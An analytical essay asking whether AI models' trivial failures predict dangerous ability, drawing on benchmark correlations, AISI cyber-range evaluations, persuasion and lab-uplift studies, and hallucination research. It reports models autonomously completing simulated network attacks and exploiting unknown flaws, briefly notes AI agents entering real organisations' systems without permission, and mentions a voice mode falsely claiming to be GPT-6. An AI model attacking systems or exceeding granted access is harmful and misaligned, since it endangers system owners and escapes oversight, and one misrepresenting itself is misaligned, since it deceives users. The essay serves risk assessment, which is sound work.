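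According to one paper, a model with very uneven abilities may be a specialist that can't carry out a complicated plan across several fields without human help. Such a model arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than one with even abilities. This is the strongest support the paper gives to the argument from trivial failure. The paper also says that impressive mathematical reasoning probably won't have much effect on society if a model lacks some minimum of memory or planning.

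They therefore recommend tracking the general floor of a model's abilities as well as its peaks. Planning a biological attack or exploiting a computer system takes a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, so a rising floor may be a sign that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans. If so, there is slightly more reason to worry when a company fixes silly failures by improving a model's general ability. But a low floor doesn't rule out sudden harm. Morris and colleagues give the example of an unexpected jump in the ability to find software flaws, which could put power grids or banks at risk before their defences catch up.

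These are arguments rather than findings. The people making them say that researchers still need to establish how measures of unevenness relate to real risks, and that the views are their own, not Google DeepMind's. Which argument applies depends largely on whether a person directs the model and can make up for its weak areas.

A weakness can also make a model dangerous. Coey's *On Jaggedness* (2026), a short personal essay, gives the example of a model that explains bioweapons well but is bad at judging why someone is asking.

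### Benchmark scores do correlate

A model's abilities are related to each other, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The ordering premise would be much weaker if they were not. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model that ranks high in coding usually ranks high in mathematics too.

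Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Methodology* explains that the index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that schools and exam boards use to compare students who sat different exams. The calculation gives each model a capability level and each benchmark a difficulty level, which is close to a mathematical form of the ordering premise.

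The single scale fits the results well. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one dimension captures about half the variation in the data behind the index, much as general intelligence (g) does in human test scores. A much weaker second dimension, the "Claudiness" of the title, separates out models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models at that end were all versions of Claude.

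Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any test will rank Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, above GPT-2, from 2019. Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. With only four models in the later group, the drop may be due to chance. Other studies have found between one and three underlying abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this disagreement mainly to differences in the models and benchmarks the studies covered.

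The reason for the correlation matters more for the ordering premise than its exact size. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at every kind of task, so a failure anywhere would be a sign of weakness everywhere. In the "contingent" one, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies pay to improve all of them. A skill that no customer pays for, such as spelling words aloud, could then stay poor without being evidence about the others. Epoch AI's writer sees the second dimension as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were unexceptional at advanced maths.

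### Whose order of difficulty?

Even a perfect correlation between benchmarks would not show that a model that fails easy tasks will also fail hard ones, because the correlation compares models with other models. Suppose every model fails at counting letters and passes at physics, but better models score higher on both tests. The models would rank in the same order on each test, even though they all failed the task people find easy and passed the one people find hard. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* counts a benchmark as difficult when capable models score low on it, regardless of how difficult people find it.

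*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the research group General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds people to the same scale as AI models. It reports that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single number can't reproduce both patterns, so the group left eight benchmarks that are easy for people out of its one-number version and then built another version with four separate abilities.

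By the end of August 2026, the leading models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These results are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill. This is something like the ordering premise applied to people, and they assumed it because they had too little data to test it.

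In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the AI systems differed in overall ability but were uneven in similar ways. They were strongest at factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest at planning actions, working out how to reach a goal and keeping track of objects out of sight.

The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A model that fails a task comparable models find easy is probably weaker than they are in general, but a screenshot of a mistake most models make is not evidence of such a weakness. There are exceptions even to this, such as GPT-5's quick version, which did worse on "blueberry" than most of the older models.

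### When an easy failure does predict a hard one

A chatbot's failure on an easy task is good evidence that it will fail a harder one if the harder task includes the easy one as a step the chatbot can't work around. The failure also has to persist, since a mistake that disappears on the second attempt or in reasoning mode may never stop a user from completing the harder task.

Coey explains the logic with a simple model from economics, in which a project's result is the product of how well each step goes. Suppose a plan has five steps, and an AI succeeds at the first four 99% of the time and at the fifth 10% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds about 10% of the time, even if the AI gets better at the first four steps. If a person who succeeds 95% of the time takes over the fifth step, the plan succeeds about 91% of the time, so the AI's weakness no longer matters much. Coey points out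 that some jobs are too messy to divide up like this, and the weakness still matters in those.

A forger who can't do arithmetic can still copy paintings, so a gallery would be wrong to relax on hearing of his weakness. He needs arithmetic to price the picture, but a calculator or an accomplice can do it for him. Forging company accounts requires arithmetic, because every column has to add up. His weakness protects the company only until he gets a spreadsheet or an accomplice.

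A chess master who can't spell is an even clearer case. Chess doesn't require spelling, so an opponent can't predict how he will play from his spelling mistakes, though a publisher should expect his book to need an editor. But if he kept failing to notice that his king was in check, an opponent should expect him to lose. A beginner can learn to notice check in an afternoon, but it matters in every game, and the rules forbid players to ask for help.

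The rule is correct about both men, unlike the ordering premise. But these cases are easy to judge because everyone knows what painting and chess involve. Nobody has an equally clear list of the steps in a serious cyberattack, or knows which of them an attacker could hand to somebody else. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into a related problem. Its model assumes that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, and when the lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires every skill at once, the calculation did not converge.

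By this rule, some viral failures matter more than others. Counting letters is seldom a step in anything dangerous, and a short program can do it instead. Overlooking that the car has to be at the car wash is more serious, because a system has to notice an unwritten requirement before it can hand it to a tool or a person. Weak planning scores like those in the August 2026 profiles are a reason to take this kind of failure seriously, at least for systems that work without supervision.

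Failures also matter less when one success is enough, as it is for an attacker who can quietly retry a plan. Coey's example is a researcher who can easily check proofs and needs only one correct proof, so only the model's best attempt counts.

### Impressive successes

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in humans, but not in AI. So when a model does brilliantly on a test, we can't assume it has the broader ability a person would need to get the same result. Her argument is uncomfortable for people who worry about AI as well as for those who don't.

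She gives several reasons for distrusting such results. A model may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A system may be right for the wrong reasons, like the 2018 program that learned to associate rulers with cancer because photographs of malignant skin lesions often included one. Small changes to a question can make a model do worse. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the same observation, that a model may answer one question correctly and make a confident mistake on a similar-looking one, so a good average does little to predict the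 next answer.

Mitchell's argument is about successes. She doesn't apply it to silly failures, but it works equally well for them. If passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can practise law, miscounting letters doesn't show that it can't break into a computer network. Someone who dismisses the "strawberry" screenshots because AI is uneven also can't treat a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad as proof that the same model could plan an attack.

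Her claim that AI skills don't predict one another is too strong if it covers benchmarks, since Epoch AI's correlations show that a model's rank in mathematics is a fair guide to its rank in coding. Her doubts about whether benchmarks predict real-life performance are better founded, because those correlations only relate one test to another. The best evidence about hacking or biological weapons therefore comes from tests that resemble those tasks as closely as possible.

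## Tests of dangerous capability in models that fail trivial tasks

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 miscounted the r's in "cranberry" for TechRadar's AI editor and, when he questioned the answer, blamed a "counting error". The following month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network in 3 of 10 attempts, each time gaining control of the whole network.

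Both cases involve a model called GPT-5.5, but the settings and tools differ. The editor typed a short question into a chatbot, in a mode he didn't specify, and got a short reply. AISI let the model act on a practice network and use up to 100 million tokens, so it could try something, see what happened and try again. Since GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in May, "GPT-5.5 got it wrong" can now refer to more than one setting.

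The chatbot was asked to count letters, the other model was asked to attack a practice network, and neither was tested on both tasks. The two results therefore don't show what a single system can and can't do under the same conditions. But people who use the argument from trivial failure infer directly from a chatbot's mistake what the model could do in the wrong hands. Anyone who had done that with "cranberry" in April would have underestimated GPT-5.5's results in May.

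Besides the simulated attack, AISI has a set of separate hacking tasks, six of which would take a human expert about eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted a token limit. Most of these task times are estimates, because AISI has timed few people on its longest tasks. AISI also warns that the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to whether AI can do it, since models do poorly on some tasks people do quickly and well on some that people find hard.

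The car wash question would even have ranked two models in the wrong order of hacking ability. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly chose to drive in all ten of Wunderlich's repeat runs, while GPT-5.5 told the TechRadar editor to walk. But GPT-5.5 finished the attack on the simulated network three times, and Opus 4.6 did not finish it in ten attempts. GPT-5.5's advice to walk was a single answer and may have been bad luck, but most viral failures are also single answers.

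### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. In April 2026 it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. On a separate set of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

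In May AISI published results for a newer version of the same model, though an outsider could not have told from the versions' names that anything had changed. The newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts per version, chance could account for much of the rise from three completed attacks to six, though the result on the second network also suggests improvement.

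Both networks were easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access to the network and faced no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Moon of Alabama quoted part of that caveat and took it to mean that the model could manage "amateur level hacking" if a network's owner let it in and switched off all defences. The blog is right that the missing defenders matter. An attacker who sets off an alarm on a real network may lose access within minutes, and the tests didn't measure that. But the blog also wrote that Mythos had done "a tiny bit better" than other models in basic hacking tests, which leaves out the main result, that no earlier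 model had finished the attack. "Amateur" is also a poor word for work that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take an expert, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends. AISI stresses that the trend is not a forecast, but a claim like Clegg's in 2023, that current models are too weak to do serious damage, may need checking again after a few months.

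### GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests left open whether a model could break into well-protected systems. OpenAI says that its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, can. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did reach that level, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later with its *Safety overview* (2026).

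Critical is the name of a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

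Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. In both, it found previously unknown flaws and built working attacks from them.

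These results come from OpenAI's own assessment, and the company didn't name an outside organisation that had confirmed the classification. They also describe the model with special access, not the version ordinary customers use. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A curious user who tests how dangerous Astra is will therefore mostly see refusals.

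The "Seventeen" video, which came out ten days after the release, contained no evidence about Astra, because the voice mode's claim to be GPT-6 was false. Viewers might still have concluded from it that the model OpenAI had just classified as Critical couldn't spell.

### Persuasion

An AI could also do harm by persuading people, for example on behalf of a fraudster or a government. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026 that has since been revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the University of Oxford, AISI and other institutions compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders.

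Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI systems moved them.

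| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
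| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two more sessions, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI persuaders included ChatGPT-4o, which had miscounted letters; Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had got the car wash question wrong; and Claude Opus 4.6, which had mishandled the slotted-spoon requests. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

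The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and groups that made more claims persuaded people more.

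The inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as the accurate ones, although a sceptic who collects hallucinations might expect a model that gets facts wrong to be a poor persuader. The share of false claims also had almost no bearing on whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

The effects mostly wore off. When researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also volunteered for paid studies, while a campaign or a fraudster has to get strangers to keep reading. So the study is strong evidence that AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can in a text conversation, but much weaker evidence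 that it could swing an election.

### The laboratory trial

Impressive test results don't always make a model dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that a skill is a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a barrier between a particular person and a particular harm. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so few barriers may remain once a model has the skill. In biology, a person also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

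Written tests had suggested that models could help beginners substantially. In one that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Participants didn't have to carry out their plans.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions. The companies' safety filters were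 off, so refusals from those filters can't explain the results.

Four people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. It also got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

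Participants' own impressions support the sceptics. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In a task that required exact genetic sequences, the models often got them wrong. This resembles models' trouble with exact characters, although Hong and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

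This trial is the best evidence in the section that strong test scores can exaggerate a danger, but the researchers describe several limits. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and they got far too few successes to detect a moderate benefit. Had AI doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of showing it. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A trained biologist might have got more out of the same models. The models are more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

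A sceptic can fairly cite the trial against the claim that a chatbot already turns anyone into a bioweapons maker, because the trial measured laboratory work. A model's count of the r's in "strawberry" could not have predicted whether the AI group would do better at growing cells than at the other tasks.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Moon of Alabama accused Anthropic of presenting a shortage of computers as caution. The accusation rests on a Financial Times report in which people with knowledge of the matter said Anthropic was waiting to release Mythos Preview widely until it could serve customers reliably. That may well be true, and it would give the company a commercial reason to wait. But Anthropic could also have been worried about hackers, so the report doesn't show that the safety reason was false.

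Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's claims about the model more thoroughly than others. The company said Mythos Preview had found thousands of additional serious flaws in software. According to an article in The Register that the blog quotes, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck put the number in April at about 40, or possibly none. An engineer called Devansh reviewed the published evidence and concluded that the flaws were real but the story around them was hype. The startup AISLE reported that small, cheap models could produce much of the same analysis when it gave them Anthropic's showcase examples.

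Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An early version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some critics saw no difference.

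The evidence about finding flaws is more mixed. At 21 large organisations that had access to the model, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered the project up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Garrity's April count was bound to be low because new flaws take time to appear in public records, but the main evidence for Anthropic's figure of "thousands" is still its own statement. Epoch AI concludes that the model's hacking ability isn't just hype, although earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

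| Claim | Who made it | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is much better at hacking than earlier models | Anthropic | AISI confirmed a clear improvement in its own tests, on networks without defenders |
| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws | Anthropic | Researchers disputed the number, and Epoch AI couldn't separate the model's skill from extra spending |
| GPT-6 Astra can break into well-protected systems unaided | OpenAI | OpenAI named no outside confirmation |
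| AI could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work | AI companies and governments | Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit in completing the work, using mid-2025 models |

The outside checks are not fully independent. AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company gives it access, and Epoch AI's index includes some scores that the companies measured themselves. But AISI isn't selling the models, and it published the caveats that Moon of Alabama quoted against it. The laboratory trial fits poorly with the theory that AI companies pay for alarming results, because its main result was reassuring and one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

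It is also hard to say whether a company benefits from reporting that its model is dangerous. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards, and it expects the safeguards to slow down some customers' legitimate work. Those are disadvantages for the company, but announcing that a model can break into well-protected systems also advertises how capable it is. Outside the test environments, AI agents entered real organisations' systems without permission in 2026, which no company would want as publicity.

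Miscounted letters are relevant to these questions only because they affect the companies' credibility. The mistakes that users found right after OpenAI's "at long last" announcement are a small reason to discount what the company says about its products' abilities, including their ability to do harm. They matter most for claims that no outsider has checked, such as the Astra classification, and very little for the 32-step attack, which AISI observed itself. AISI says it is building practice networks with active defences, and results from those would give a doubter far better evidence about Astra than more tests of counting letters in words like "cranberry".

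## Hallucination, unreliability and harm

GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of its ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack and failed in the other seven. A sceptic can argue from those failures, without mentioning spelling, that a system that often makes mistakes and doesn't notice them can't carry out a long, difficult plan, because one mistake will eventually ruin it. This is the strongest version of the argument from trivial failure. It doesn't need the ordering premise, only errors that are frequent, unnoticed and fatal to the plan. Hallucinations are its best evidence, because a model that confidently states a falsehood has made an error and given no sign of noticing.

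### Why models make things up

On 11 May 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers to two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. A model trained on enough text makes few spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can only learn those that appear in its training text, preferably several times. Kalai and his co-authors use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are missing from that text. If a butterfly collector has caught many species only once, there are probably many more that he hasn't caught at all. Similarly, if 20% of the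 birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The general result compares writing true statements with recognising them:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the error rate from using the model's probabilities to sort statements into true and false, in a test where half are true. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make. For a question about one person's birthday, there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false dates, so $|V|/|E|$ is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, is small if the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the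 training text.

If a person's birthday never appeared in training, a model can only guess whether a given date is the right one. So err_iiv is about one half, and the formula gives an error rate near 100%. The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, so cleaning up the data would not be enough to prevent hallucinations.

The second stage is meant to correct this, and it does reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the remaining ones persist because of how the field scores models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses always does at least as well as one that admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

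OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many false statements. Kalai and his co-authors propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

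People who rate answers during training add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training rewards the model for sounding sure.

The scoring explanation is plausible, but it is convenient for an AI company because it puts part of the blame on benchmarks that outsiders designed. OpenAI decides what to reward when it trains its models, and the low error rate of GPT-5-thinking-mini suggests that a company can reduce guessing without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

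### Glue on pizza was a different kind of error

Google's AI Overviews took its May 2024 tip to put glue on pizza from a joke on Reddit. Kalai et al. treat such cases separately, as "garbage in, garbage out". ChatGPT, by contrast, seems to have made up its false answer about the first woman to climb Aoraki/Mount Cook.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" would not have prevented the glue answer, because the system had a source but failed to recognise it as a joke. Searching the web helps with questions about birthdays, but it also exposes a system to more jokes that it could repeat as fact.

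The two kinds of error also differ when someone repeats the question. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time, so anyone who asked twice could tell that something was wrong. A system that relies on the same bad page may give the same bad answer every time, which makes it look reliable. A repeated error would therefore cause more trouble for someone using a model to plan an attack, because asking again wouldn't expose it.

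### Is hallucination mathematically incurable?

Claims like Moon of Alabama's that such errors are mathematically incurable often go back to a proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The proof is valid under its own definitions, but these are far from what people usually mean by "hallucination".

Xu et al. assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function they call the ground truth. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, there is always at least one question on which it doesn't reproduce that answer. They number all the models and all the possible questions, then choose the ground truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question. With a slightly different construction,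 every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof relies only on the fact that language models are computer programs. It applies equally to a pocket calculator, because we can always define "correct" as something the calculator doesn't display. It doesn't measure how often a model will be wrong about questions people actually ask, whose answers weren't chosen to contradict the model.

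Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version of the impossibility result, in which a question may have several acceptable answers. They also show that the probability of a hallucination can be brought arbitrarily close to zero. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can be extremely unlikely to come up. There are infinitely many whole numbers with more than a million digits, but hardly anyone will ever ask a chatbot to add two of them.

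Their result also requires enough good training data and a trainer who knows roughly how long the inputs will be. Because they assume nothing about how language or facts are structured, training could take far more data than any company has. So the theorem doesn't show that hallucinations will disappear in practice, but it does show that when a real model hallucinates often, the impossibility proof doesn't explain why.

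The birthday result is closer to real models, but it covers a model straight out of pretraining. A company can avoid the bound by making the model decline to answer more often than its training text would suggest, which makes it less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would be useless for most purposes, so the practical problem is to reduce false answers without losing too many true ones.

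Press coverage blurred the distinction between imperfect accuracy and inevitable hallucination. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported that hallucinations will always be part of language models. In its own post, OpenAI calls hallucinations a "fundamental challenge" and says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. But it rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer.

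Training can't remove some limits on AI. For example, no program can quickly solve problems that provably require a very long computation. But people face the same limits, and a human attacker can cause harm despite making mistakes. So even a proof that a model will always make some mistakes would be little evidence against danger unless it also showed that those mistakes would stop an attack.

### How often models err, and whether they notice

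In April 2026 the same four researchers published a revised, peer-reviewed study in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave four leading models, in their default settings, the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly and about 28% wrongly, and declined to answer almost none.

The researchers also tried a simple check in which the model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and replied only if they agreed. The table shows the results with and without the check. Each share of wrong answers is the difference between two published scores, so rounding may put it off by a point.

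| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

SimpleQA asks about details such as the years in which a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president, so these rates are much higher than a typical user would see. All four models also have successors by now. The comparison between the columns is more informative than the rates. Asking twice removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, because many invented answers change from one attempt to the next, like Kalai's birthdays. It also removed some right answers, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard score might not adopt it.

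The study also contains evidence for the sceptic. The researchers told the models that they would lose points for a wrong answer and get credit for not answering. The models did decline more often as the penalty rose, but they still overestimated what they knew. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine times the reward for a right one, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

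Some of this overconfidence seems to come from the later stage of training. In a test OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after further training. So a model may already have the information it needs to notice its own errors before it is trained to be a chatbot.

Models can also do well when a question makes it easy to admit ignorance. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbes and could answer "NA" for an unknown one. The models made something up in 33.6% of replies, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small model from Meta's Llama family. GPT-5 was wrong only 2.5% of the time, compared with about 44% on SimpleQA. The comparison is rough because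 the tasks differ in more than the permission to say "NA", but it shows that a single figure for how often GPT-5 hallucinates means little.

According to *PhantomBench* (2026), models are also more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in their training text. This gives the sceptic a reasonable argument about weapons, because the most important details tend to be specialised and seldom written down. The laboratory trial, in which models often got exact genetic sequences wrong, is consistent with this.

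### What errors do to a long plan

The 50-step plan described earlier worked about 8% of the time at 95% success per step. With 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated attack, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

So the plan works about 19% of the time, which is the sceptic's case. But if the system notices each error and retries the failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds with probability $0.9975^{32}$, or about 92%, even though the error rate per try is still 5%.

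Real systems fall somewhere in between, since they notice some of their errors and miss others.

| Share of errors the system notices and retries once | Chance that all 32 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Half | 43% |
| Nine in ten | 79% |
| All | 92% |

A system that notices half of its errors therefore does about as well as one that makes half as many, which would give 44%. The sceptic's argument depends at least as much on the claim that AI does not notice its errors as on the claim that it makes them often.

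An attacker can also repeat the whole plan. If it works 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

All these figures assume independence, meaning that one outcome doesn't change the chances of the next. That assumption fails in several ways, which don't all favour the same side.

Repeated attempts may all fail for the same reason. If a plan always works against 30 of 100 companies and never against the other 70, an attacker who picks one company at random has a 30% chance of success, and trying ten times on that company doesn't raise it. The car wash results show a similar pattern. A model with an independent 30% chance of saying "drive" on each run would be wrong ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, yet 33 of Wunderlich's 53 models never chose to drive in ten runs. An attacker can make attempts less dependent on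 each other by rewording the request, switching models or choosing another target.

Errors can also cluster within a single attempt, which helps the attacker. If a system does everything right in 95 runs out of 100 and everything wrong in the other five, each step is still right 95% of the time, but the whole plan works 95% of the time instead of 19%. On the other hand, an early mistake may spoil later steps that would otherwise have gone well. For example, a model that misidentifies the computer it has broken into will choose actions suited to a different machine.

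### What METR's measurements add

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has evidence on how reliability falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five.

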